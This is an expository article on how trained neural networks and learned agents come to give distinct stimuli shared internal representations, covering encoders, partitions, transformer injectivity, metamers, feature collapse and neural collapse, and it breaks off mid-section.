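# How learned agents merge distinct stimuli into shared internal representations

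## Stimuli, representations and many-to-one maps

An artificial agent is a program that receives inputs and chooses actions. A learned agent acquires its rule for choosing actions through training, which adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network, called weights, until the actions turn out well by some measure. The inputs usually vary far more than the task requires. A program that learns a video game from the screen may receive millions of different pictures but have only a handful of buttons to press, and many of those pictures require the same button for the same reason. Over training, the network often comes to produce similar, and sometimes identical, internal activity for such pictures. The agent will then treat an unfamiliar input like whichever familiar ones produce the same activity.

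A *stimulus* is one input to the agent, such as an image, a token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole prompt. Its *representation* is the pattern of activity it produces at a stated place in the network. Distinct stimuli *merge* when they come to share a representation, exactly or within a stated tolerance.

### From a picture to an action

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a network on seven Atari games. The stimulus is a stack of the four most recent screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The first layer slides 16 small filters across the stack. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero, so the result is large where the picture matches the filter's pattern. This produces 16 maps of 20 by 20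 numbers. A second layer does the same to those maps with 32 filters and produces 2,592 numbers. Each of the 256 units in the next layer takes a weighted sum of all 2,592 and replaces a negative sum with zero. The last layer has one output per available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and each output estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action now.

All these intermediate numbers are called *activations*. The zeroing step already discards information, because two pictures that bring a unit to −3 and −40 both end up as 0 there.

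Such a network can be divided into two parts. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the output for an input x as ψ(φ(x)), where the *encoder* φ maps stimuli to representations and the *readout* ψ, the later part, turns a representation into a value, a prediction or an action. The dividing point is partly a matter of convenience. Sokar and Castro put it after the filter layers, whereas Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, include one more layer in the encoder, so their representation is a list of 256 numbers. In one version of their agent, two readouts use that list, one to choose actions and one to estimate how well things are going. Because the dividing point varies, anyone claiming that two stimuli share a representation has to specify the layer.

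A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Formally, it assigns to each stimulus a probability for every action. A *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action. Mnih and colleagues used the change in game score, reduced to +1, 0 or −1. The agent is trained to collect a high total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. This discounted total is the sum of γᵗrₜ over time steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is between 0 and 1.

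The weights start out random. After each action the procedure compares the network's estimate Q for that action with a better-informed target y, which is the reward that actually arrived plus γ times the network's best estimate for the next situation. The squared gap (y − Q)² is the error. Its *gradient* records, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved a little, and the procedure moves all the weights a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

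θ ← θ + η (y − Q) ∇Q

where θ stands for all the weights and η for the step size. This update reaches the encoder through the readout. By the chain rule, an encoder weight moves only in so far as moving it would alter an estimate of reward. Nothing in this error asks the encoder to keep a faithful copy of the picture.

The same description fits language models. The stimulus is a prompt, successive layers turn its tokens into lists of numbers, and the readout uses the last token's list to predict the next token.

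### More situations than internal states

An agent that is part of its environment cannot have a separate internal state for every situation the environment might be in. One reason, given in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is that an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the whole agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a small machine running inside a much larger computation. It proves that the size of the agent's finite internal state space limits its capacity, so some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond it. Adding capacity raises this limit but never removes it, because the environment is always larger. The "big world hypothesis" comes from Javed and Sutton, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*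 (2025) quotes it as the claim that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment".

If each pixel takes one of 256 grey levels, the Atari network has 2²²⁵⁷⁹² possible stimuli. If the computer stores each of the 256 units in the last layer before the output as a 32-bit number, that layer can take at most 2⁸¹⁹² states, so many stimuli must share a state. But nearly all of the possible stimuli are visual noise that no game ever displays, so this count doesn't prove that the network merges any of the screens the agent encounters.

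The counting argument is even weaker for language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard transformer (the network design behind most language models) almost surely gives different prompts different last-token representations. For any two prompts, the distance between their representations is a very smooth function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and gradient steps do not move them into it. The same group also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same representation.

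There are exceptions. Two tokens with identical input vectors would merge, and prompts might merge in a network with a non-smooth operation, such as the zeroing step in the Atari network. Coarse rounding also produces collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

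The theorem and the counting argument are compatible because the theorem concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A representation made of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a representation, but a search through billions of prompts has no realistic chance of finding a pair. A good deal of merging also happens before the prompt exists, since two people with quite different problems can type the same question. Inside a language model, exact merging of prompts seems to be a curiosity, and the cases worth studying are those where representations come close together or where the difference between them doesn't affect the readout.

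### Partitions, cells and quotients

Let f be the map from stimuli to representations at some chosen layer, and call two stimuli equivalent when f gives them the same representation. Every stimulus then belongs to exactly one group of equivalent stimuli. The division of all stimuli into these groups is a *partition*, each group is a *cell*, and the set of cells is the *quotient*. For example, sorting a pack of cards by suit gives a partition with four cells of thirteen cards each, so the quotient has four elements. Someone who knows only which cell a card belongs to can tell whether it is a heart, but not its rank.

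A readout that has access only to the representation cannot distinguish stimuli in the same cell, so a policy built on it must give them all the same action probabilities. Later layers can merge cells, but they cannot separate two stimuli that reach them as identical numbers unless some other route carries the difference past the merge. Two networks that use quite different activity patterns but group the stimuli in the same way have the same partition, and suitable readouts could give them the same policy.

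### Sensor, architecture and training

Some merging happens before the input reaches the network. Mnih and colleagues converted the Atari screen to grey, and this step is still in use. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the standard formula Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, where R, G and B are a pixel's red, green and blue levels, from 0 to 255. Full blue (B = 255, the others zero) gives 29.07 and a dark red (R = 97, the others zero) gives 29.00, so both round to the same grey level. Full red rounds to 76, so the conversion merges some reds with some blues but keeps other pairs distinct.

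Shrinking an image can similarly erase differences between stimuli. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied maze agents whose view was reduced from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. Thin line-shaped objects vanished about half the time, and gem-shaped ones about a fifth of the time. When they later made the background pure black, a black line on it became invisible. Training can't recover such differences because the network never receives them, but more input sometimes can. A single Atari screen often doesn't determine the state of the game, since a still picture of a ball doesn't show which way it is moving. This is a good reason to give the network four screens at once.

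Other merging comes from the architecture, the fixed wiring of the network. The usual example is insensitivity to position, and people often overstate it. Sliding the same filter across a picture makes a layer *equivariant*: if the cross moves to the right, the bump of activity in the map moves to the right too. That is different from *invariance*, where the output stays the same. One way to get closer to invariance is global average pooling, which replaces each map F of height H and width W by its mean,

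g = (1/HW) Σ Fᵢⱼ

and a mean does not depend on where in the map the large values sit. Even so the merging is imperfect. As Trumpp and colleagues note, filters can pick up absolute position from the padding at the picture's edge, and skipping pixels between stops breaks the neat correspondence between shifts. They added pooling to a standard game-playing encoder and found it less sensitive to position, though not indifferent to it.

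Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, separated the effects of architecture from those of training. They trained networks to recognise small images at one spot near the left edge of a large black canvas, then tested them with the same images all over it. Without earlier training, most networks did badly away from the trained spot, the exception being DenseNet-121. ResNet-50 failed even though it has a pooling layer, while VGG16 reached 98% once the experimenters gave it one. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, improved the results in every case. Since the pretrained networks had the same architecture as the others, their extra tolerance to position must have come from the weights.

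Learned merging of this kind is also less permanent. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on images of 3D objects placed all over the canvas, then trained them further with the same images in one place only. Accuracy across the canvas then fell from at least 95% to about 80%. Throughout the experiment, though, correct labels at two positions show only that the network responds alike to both. It could still represent them differently.

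### Eight stimuli

A small made-up task shows how much training can leave undetermined. An object is red or blue, is a cross or a ring, and stands against plain or striped walls, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stimuli. The agent's colour camera gives the network a different input for each one. The agent can touch the object or leave it. Touching a red cross gives a reward of +1, touching a blue ring gives −1, and leaving the object gives 0. Training shows only red crosses and blue rings, equally often and with the walls chosen at random, so the agent sees four of the eight stimuli and never sees a red ring or a blue cross.

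The best possible average reward in training is 0.5, because a red cross yields at most +1, a blue ring yields at most 0, and each appears half the time (½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5).

An encoder with a single cell, which gives all eight stimuli the same representation, cannot earn the full 0.5. Its policy must touch both objects with the same probability p, so the average reward is ½p − ½p = 0. Two cells divided by wall also average 0, because each wall appears with red crosses and blue rings in equal numbers. Two cells divided by colour can earn the full 0.5 with the policy "touch if red, leave if blue", because in training the red cell contains only red crosses and the blue cell only blue rings. Two cells divided by shape do equally well with "touch if cross, leave if ring". The colour and shape partitions both put an object against plain walls in the same cell as the same object against striped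 walls.

| Object, against either wall | In training? | Reward for touching | Action under the colour partition | Action under the shape partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | yes | +1 | touch | touch |
| Blue ring | yes | −1 | leave | leave |
| Red ring | no | not specified | touch | leave |
| Blue cross | no | not specified | leave | touch |

Partitions other than those by colour and shape can also earn 0.5. Of the 127 ways to divide eight stimuli into two cells, any that puts both red-cross stimuli in one cell and both blue-ring stimuli in the other earns 0.5. The four stimuli missing from training can go in either cell, which gives 2⁴ = 16 such partitions. Four of the 16 ignore the walls: they divide the stimuli by colour, by shape, into blue rings and everything else, or into red crosses and everything else. An encoder that kept all eight stimuli distinct and left the grouping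 to the readout could also earn 0.5. The best policies for all of these encoders choose the same action and collect the same reward on every stimulus in training, and can differ only on red rings and blue crosses.

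## When two stimuli count as sharing a representation

In the eight-stimulus task, an encoder with two cells and an encoder that keeps all eight stimuli distinct can lead to the same actions and the same reward. Someone who only watches the agent's behavior therefore can't tell whether two stimuli have merged. They have to compare the activations and decide how similar these must be to count as shared. There are at least four standards for this, and the same pair of stimuli can count as merged under one but not under another.

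### Four standards

Suppose the chosen layer has only two units. Stimulus A produces the activations (1.00, 0.02) and stimulus B produces (1.00, −0.02).

The strictest standard, *exact identity*, requires every activation in the layer to be equal for both stimuli. Cells and partitions are defined by this relation. A and B don't meet the standard because their second activations differ by 0.04. Exact identity doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since a reversible transformation of the activations, such as a rotation, never merges distinct points or separates identical ones.

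*Closeness* is looser, requiring only that the distance between the two patterns be at most some tolerance ε. A and B are 0.04 apart, so they count as merged if ε is 0.05 and as separate if it is 0.01. A sensible tolerance depends on how far apart the patterns for two randomly chosen stimuli usually are, because multiplying every activation by 100 and dividing the readout's weights by 100 would increase the distance between A and B to 4 without changing the network's outputs. Closeness also need not partition the stimuli, since A can be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are more than ε apart.

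*Agreement on a feature* compares only part of the representation, such as one unit or one direction in the space of activations. A and B agree perfectly on the first coordinate and disagree on the second. The claim that a network represents the colour of red crosses and red rings alike is of this kind, and it can be true even if the rest of their representations differ greatly. Each choice of feature gives its own partition of the stimuli.

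To test *causal interchangeability*, an experimenter runs the network on A, replaces the activations at some place with the ones B produced there, and runs the later layers. The stimuli are interchangeable at that place if the later computation comes out the same. This depends on the readout, so the same two patterns of activity can be merged for one readout and separate for another. If the readout outputs the first coordinate, the result is 1.00 for both stimuli. If it multiplies the second coordinate by 50, the result is 50 × 0.02 = 1.00 for A and 50 × (−0.02) = −1.00 for B, so an agent that touches only objects with a positive output would touch A and leave B.

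For a linear readout with weights w, the two outputs can differ by at most the length of w times the distance between the patterns. This limit is 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 for the first readout and 50 × 0.04 = 2 for the second. A small distance is therefore evidence that the stimuli share a representation only if the later layers don't amplify it.

How much activity the experimenter swaps also matters. If they replace a whole layer and no other route bypasses it, the network will produce the output it would have produced for B, which shows only whether A and B led to the same output to begin with. Replacing a few units, or one token's activations within a prompt, is more informative when everything else still comes from A.

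### What equal behaviour leaves open

Two other stimuli might have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a readout that adds the two coordinates. Both outputs are 1, although the patterns are 1.41 apart and differ on both coordinates. The patterns also aren't interchangeable unit by unit, because replacing the first stimulus's first activation with the second's gives (0, 0), and the output drops to 0. The stimuli agree on the sum, which is the one feature the readout uses. If the agent acts whenever the sum exceeds 0.5, stimuli with different sums can also lead to the same action, as (1, 0) and (0, 3) do with sums of 1 and 3.

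A similar ambiguity affects whole networks. *Learning the identity* (2026) writes a network as f = g₂ ∘ g₁, where g₁ produces the representation and g₂ turns it into the output. For any reversible map h, the pair h ∘ g₁ and g₂ ∘ h⁻¹ computes the same function with a different representation in the middle. Because h is reversible, it can't merge or split stimuli, but it can stretch the distances between them and move a feature from one unit to others. The ambiguity also arose in the paper's experiments, where small networks trained only to reproduce their input often learned individual layers that were far from copying it.

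The same behaviour can therefore have different causes. Suppose the agent in the eight-stimulus task touches a red cross against both plain and striped walls. Its encoder may have lost the wall pattern, leaving no usable internal difference between the two stimuli. This is *merging in perception*. Or the encoder may keep the wall pattern while the readout gives both stimuli a value of 1. This is *merging in valuation*. Or the readout may give them values of 0.9 and 0.2, and the agent touches both only because each value is higher than the 0 it expects for leaving. In this last case the stimuli share only a response, and a third option worth 0.5 would make the agent treat them differently.

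### Prompts in a language model

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely get different last-token states in decoder-only transformers, where each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. They count two states as the same only if they are exactly equal.

1. For two fixed prompts s and s′, let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², where r is the last token's state and θ stands for all the weights. Every component of the network is real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it around each point, so h is real-analytic too. This is the smoothness that confines collisions to a set of zero volume, unless h is zero everywhere.
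2. To rule out "everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, one can switch off the rest of the network so that the last state contains only that token's vector and its position. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head, a component that copies information between positions, to look at the first mismatch. Random starting weights therefore produce a collision with probability zero.
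3. A training step moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training error. Outside another set of zero volume, this map is locally reversible. It can bend and stretch a region of possible weights, but can't flatten it onto the collision set. The same holds after any finite number of steps.

To look for collisions, the group sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two other large text collections and a set of Python code, and compared the states of about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The closest pair was 0.620 apart in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 9.020 apart in the final layer of Phi-4-mini. The minimum distances in the first layer were far smaller, at 0.001 and 0.014. The researchers then took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion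 pairs per model in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They found no collisions there either. Their algorithm also recovered each of 100 prompts exactly from the states of all its tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small.

This is good evidence against exact merging on ordinary text, but a threshold of 10⁻⁶ doesn't show whether two prompts are close by any standard relevant to the model's computation. The theorem has narrow exceptions, such as giving two tokens the same input vector, or giving two positions the same code and tuning the other weights to hide the difference. Rounding breaks the smoothness that the proof needs, but the group found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

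Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the result from hidden states to output probabilities. They argue that two different prompts almost surely give different probabilities for the next token, even if the most likely token is the same. So if "behaviour" means the full list of probabilities, exactly equal behaviour is as rare as exactly equal states.

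Earlier work had found different prompts with nearly identical representations. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. It proved that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, assuming that positional information fades to zero with distance. This happens because attention forms weighted averages, and one more copy of a token hardly changes the average over a long sequence.

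Rounding can make two nearly equal representations identical. In a simplified case, the input is a 0 followed by n ones, and the last token gives equal weight to every position. The average is n/(n + 1), which is 0.98039 for 50 ones and 0.98077 for 51. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the available values just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so both averages round to 0.98047. A later layer that receives only this average can't distinguish the two sequences.

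In Gemma 7B, a language model from 2024, Barbero and colleagues found that differences between internal states shrank to near the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed this convergence, and placing a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. The Gemini result is weaker evidence of merging because they did not measure that model's activations, and because a hint that the answer might not be a 1 helped considerably.

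The two results are compatible. A distance can shrink towards zero as prompts get longer, as 1/n does, without being zero at any finite length. The experiments also used very different text. On their natural prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the minimum distance in GPT-2 Small rose with length and then levelled off. Near-collisions seem to occur mainly with long, repetitive input.

Saying that two prompts have merged in a language model can therefore mean that their states are too close for the model's numerical precision to distinguish, as with the runs of ones. More often, it is useful to claim that the states match on a particular feature, or that swapping one for the other changes the later computation by less than a stated amount. Each of these claims is incomplete without a layer, a token position, a tolerance and a readout.

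### Searching for merged stimuli

Researchers can look for merged pairs by comparing natural stimuli, which is slow, or they can build them. A *model metamer* is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a given natural input at some stage of a network. The name comes from the study of human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

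Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started each metamer from white noise. They held the network's weights fixed and adjusted the input by gradient descent until the activations it produced matched those for a natural image or sound. They accepted the result only if the match was much better than for random pairs of training examples on three measures, and if the network put both inputs in the same class. Random pairs are a sensible baseline for judging how close the activations are. In a network without bypasses, a match at one stage carries over to all later stages, but earlier stages can still differ.

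People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised fewer metamers from later stages of all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, and did little better than guessing at the last stages. Many of these images looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as readily as the originals. Results were similar for two speech networks, for which listeners had to pick a word out of 793. Metamers from networks trained without category labels were no easier for people to recognise, so labels can't be the whole explanation.

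*Adversarial training*, which adds small worst-case alterations to the training images while keeping their labels, made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than natural images. How well people recognised a metamer also depended on whether other networks recognised it. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of this merging is specific to each network and goes beyond what the task requires.

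*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports that conclusion. It again found that late-stage metamers of single networks were unrecognisable, but images that matched several networks at once could look natural. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), however, searched for matching images without gradients. In the late layers of standard networks, it found images that were further from the original than ordinary metamers, yet other networks recognised them far more often. So a group of merged stimuli may contain both noise and recognisable pictures, and the search method partly determines which of them a researcher sees. Metamers prove that merged pairs exist, but they don't show how often an agent will meet one. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) has since applied the method to networks that process graphs.

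Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, instead used a reversible image classifier, which merges nothing. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, from which one can compute the image exactly. To choose a class, it uses only the first numbers on the list, one for each of the 10 or 1,000 classes, and ignores the rest. On ImageNet, its top choice was wrong 29.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% to 30.4% for four other networks.

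The researchers took the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n)

where z_s stands for the class scores of the first image and z̃_n for the ignored numbers of the second. The new image looked like the second one, but all its class scores were exactly those of the first. By exact identity over the full list, nothing had merged, while for the readout of class scores a picture of almost anything could merge with a picture of almost anything else. On handwritten digits, a new classifier trained on the ignored numbers did better than the original one, so the relevant information was still in the network.

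*Excessive invariance* is their term for a network's failure to respond to differences that matter to the task. To see how it arises, they added a pixel to each training digit whose position revealed the answer. Two networks, one of them reversible, made no errors in training. When the researchers removed the pixel, the reversible network's error rate was 57.1% and the other's was 73.8%. In another version, the background texture revealed the answer in training but was assigned at random in the test, and the error rates were 73.7% and 87.8%. The usual training objective rewards a correct label, so once the pixel is enough to determine the label, training does little to make the network use the digit's shape as well.

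The group partly fixed this by training a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and training the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the class into the numbers that the readout uses. The reversible network's error rate fell from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small alterations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to alterations that change an image's true class but not the network's answer. This seems to conflict with Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but they started from noise, whereas Jacobsen looked for failures close to a natural image. Adversarial training could plausibly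 remove strange, distant images from a merged group while also causing the network to merge nearby images that it should keep separate.

### Phenomena that resemble merging

Merging of stimuli is different from *superposition* of features, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so unrelated features share units. For example, a network might represent three features on two units by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The second and third features have the same effect on the first unit but opposite effects on the second, so stimuli with different single features remain distinct. Superposition can still cause merging when features occur together. In this example, the three directions add up to (0, 0), so a stimulus with all three features has the same representation as one with none.

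In *association*, the agent learns that one stimulus goes with another. A tone that predicts a reward may set off activity related to the reward, but the agent can still tell the two apart. *Mode collapse* is a loss of variety in a system's outputs, as when an image generator draws nearly the same face for every request. The outputs can be alike even when the internal states differ. The Feature Collapse theorem, despite its similar name, does concern the merging of words that play the same role in a task.

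Some researchers also compare how two separate models represent the same stimulus. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025), for example, shows that certain linear networks learn the same representation up to rotation and scaling. This similarity between models doesn't show whether either model merges two stimuli.

### One concept in disconnected pieces

A network can respond correctly to every member of a group without having a single internal representation of the group. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that conventional training tends to produce this outcome. Under their *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis, information about a single concept is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts (fracture), and pieces that should be independent interfere with one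 another (entanglement).

Kumar and colleagues draw their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. They took the network behind a picture of a skull and rearranged it into layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network of the same design by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

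The skull is nearly symmetrical, so a pixel and its mirror image usually need the same colour. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist. A unit with such a pattern gives both pixels the same activation long before the output. In the trained network, the two sides don't appear to match until the output layer, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Varying single weights in the bred network produced orderly changes, such as a wider or narrower mouth, while doing so in the trained network produced distorted skulls.

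One objection is that the trained network may contain tidy features spread over many units, so looking at units one by one is misleading. A change of coordinates can't make two distinct patterns identical, but it could reveal a direction along which mirrored pixels agree. Kumar and colleagues looked along the main directions of variation and also altered the weights in random directions, and they still found disorder. This makes the objection less plausible, at least for these pictures.

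The evidence from large language models is much thinner. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that fracture can remain after the errors disappear, as the perfect skull shows. That is fair, but it means correct answers can't refute the hypothesis. A few wrong answers can't establish it either, because a model might have one mechanism for addition and sometimes fail to give it the right input. Testing the hypothesis would require intervening on the activations or weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a similar point by locating fracture in the gap between representations that agree on observed outputs and representations that also agree under intervention.

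The cause of fracture is also unclear. Kumar and colleagues point out that networks evolved toward a fixed target picture also became bloated, so gradient descent may not be the cause. They leave open whether more data would unify the fractured representations.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the comparison with a picture of a butterfly and then tried to reduce the disorder through training. They added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, and penalised the first network when the compression failed. The activations became visibly more regular. They used the same penalty on a small transformer learning division modulo 97. The ordinary version fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the penalty, the median run solved new ones in about a twelfth as many steps. This suggests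 that regular representations are useful, though it doesn't prove that fracture caused the delay. Sheppard and colleagues say the mechanistic understanding of fracture is still undeveloped.

If mirrored pixels agree only at the output, further training on one side of a picture should be able to make their outputs differ. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested this by retraining networks on pixels from one side. Over 20 rounds, the bred networks got slightly worse, while the conventionally trained ones forgot their earlier training much faster. The conventionally trained networks did far better when the retraining used pixels from across the centre of the picture and only scaled the whole output up or down, since any such network can rescale its output without changing its earlier layers. How easily further training separates two stimuli therefore seems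 to depend on both how the network represents them and what it has to learn next.

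## Why training merges stimuli that play the same role

Training can remove a difference in how a model represents two stimuli, although further training can also separate them. The simplest case is a pair of words in a language model, where each token has its own *embedding*, a list of adjustable numbers that serves as its input vector. Suppose "sofa" and "couch" are single tokens that occur equally often in exactly the same contexts, with the same words following them. Their embeddings differ at first because the starting weights are random.

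### The gradient argument

Let E(e) be the average prediction error for a word with embedding e. The two words have the same contexts and targets, so E is the same function for both. Besides following the gradient, many training procedures use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. The combined update is

e ← e − η(∇E(e) + λe)

where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Write δ for the difference between the two embeddings. When they are close together, their gradients differ by about hδ, where h is the *curvature* of E, the rate at which its slope changes between them. Subtracting one word's update from the other's gives

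δ ← [1 − η(h + λ)]δ

An embedding has many dimensions, and this formula holds separately along each main direction of curvature. With η = 0.1 and h + λ = 0.2, each step leaves 98% of the difference. About 13% remains after 100 steps, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, and less than two billionths remains after 1,000. The two words come together because both move towards the same low point of E, even though no step compares them.

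If h and λ are both zero, the factor is 1 and the difference persists however long training lasts. The curvature h is zero along any direction that the later layers ignore, because moving an embedding along it changes no prediction, so only weight decay removes a difference in that direction. In an agent, curvature alone may therefore merge two stimuli only in valuation, so that the readout treats them alike but an internal difference remains. Weight decay can remove that difference as well, merging the stimuli in perception.

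The argument holds only locally. If the curvature between the embeddings is negative and outweighs λ, the difference between them grows, and the words may settle at separate minima. In classification, the curvature also fades as the predictions approach certainty, so late merging depends mostly on weight decay.

Real words also differ in frequency. A common word's embedding receives more gradient steps than a rare one's, but weight decay usually shrinks both at every step, so words that play the same role can fail to merge. Suppose two such words each have a one-number embedding with E(e) = ½(e − 1)² and λ = 0.1. If one appears in half of the steps, it settles where 0.5(e − 1) + 0.1e = 0, which is e ≈ 0.83. If the other appears in a twentieth of them, it settles at about 0.33.

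The network computes every image's representation with the same weights, so a training step that improves the output for one image changes the representations of others. If the first layer multiplies the pixels by a matrix W, the results for images a and b differ by W(a − b). In the eight-stimulus task, a red cross against plain walls and a red cross against striped walls differ only in the wall pattern. They have the same target, so training reduces the pattern's effect on the output. This change also affects how the network processes red rings, which the agent never sees in training. Shared weights can also prevent merging. If the task included other objects whose reward depended on the walls, their gradients would preserve W's response to the pattern, and only a later layer could merge the two red crosses.

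### Words with interchangeable roles

Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2024), in *Feature Collapse*, prove a stronger result for an artificial task. They use *feature collapse* to mean that a network gives the same representation to parts of its input that play the same role, such as two patches of grass in a photograph.

The 2023 version of *Feature Collapse* used 1,200 words, divided equally among three concepts: vegetable, dairy and meat. Each of 1,000 classes had its own random sequence of 15 concepts. Every sentence in a class followed that sequence, with a random word of the right kind in place of each concept. Replacing "cheese" with "butter", another dairy word, therefore never changed a sentence's class. The network looked up a 100-number embedding for each word, joined the 15 embeddings end to end, and computed a score for each class as a weighted sum of the resulting 1,500 numbers.

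When all words were equally common and each class had only five training sentences, the network classified every test sentence correctly. Words for the same concept had nearly identical embeddings, and the three groups lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

According to the theorem, if the words within each concept are equally common, the error is lowest when the words for each concept share one embedding and the embeddings of different concepts are equally spaced. Under a further technical condition, every set of weights with the lowest error has this form. The proof replaces the training set with the *large-sample limit*, an average over all the sentences that each class could generate. In that limit, two words for the same concept have exactly the same contexts. In the experiment, each word occurred only about 60 times, so the contexts matched only approximately.

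The proof also assumes that the classes are symmetric, so that no sequence of concepts has a special position. This is true if every possible sequence is a class, which would take 3¹⁵ (about 14 million) classes. The experiments fell far short of both assumptions, but the theorem still predicted the embeddings well. The predicted length was 1.422, and the measured average was 1.41, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

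When some words are much more common than others, whether words in the same concept merge depends on normalization. Laurent and colleagues made the second most common word in each concept half as frequent as the most common one, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The embeddings for a concept still pointed in the same direction, but common words had longer ones, as in the one-number example above. They then added *LayerNorm*, which subtracts the mean of an embedding's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This turns both (2, −2) and (0.5, −0.5) into (1, −1), so embeddings that differ only in length become identical. Laurent and colleagues prove that, with LayerNorm, the lowest error again requires words in the same concept to have identical representations, whatever their frequencies.

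With five training sentences per class, the network without LayerNorm scored 45% on test sentences, and the network with it scored 100%. The readout has separate weights for each position in the sentence. In a small sample, one position may by chance receive mostly common words and another mostly rare ones, so the readout learns different weights for the same concept in the two positions. With 500 sentences per class, these chance differences averaged out, and both networks scored 100%.

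In that larger experiment, the network without LayerNorm classified all test sentences correctly even though its embeddings still differed in length. This is a counterexample to Laurent and colleagues' claim that identical embeddings are essential for good generalization. The network needed consistent readout weights, and merging the embeddings is one way to get these from little data.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that trained transformers almost surely keep prompts distinct, but their theorem covers only a finite number of training steps. It doesn't conflict with feature collapse, in which representations become identical in the limit that the weights approach. If each step multiplies a difference by 0.98, the difference approaches zero but never reaches it in a finite number of steps. Words in a real language also rarely have exactly the same role, so their embeddings will usually approach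 slightly different points.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that image classifiers merge all the training images of a class. They trained three classifier designs on seven standard datasets, each with the same number of images in every class, and continued long after the networks had labelled almost every training image correctly. In this *terminal phase*, the labels can hardly improve, but the training error can still fall. That error is the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches 1.

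Papyan and colleagues recorded the activations in the last layer before the readout. Four changes, which they call *neural collapse*, occurred together:

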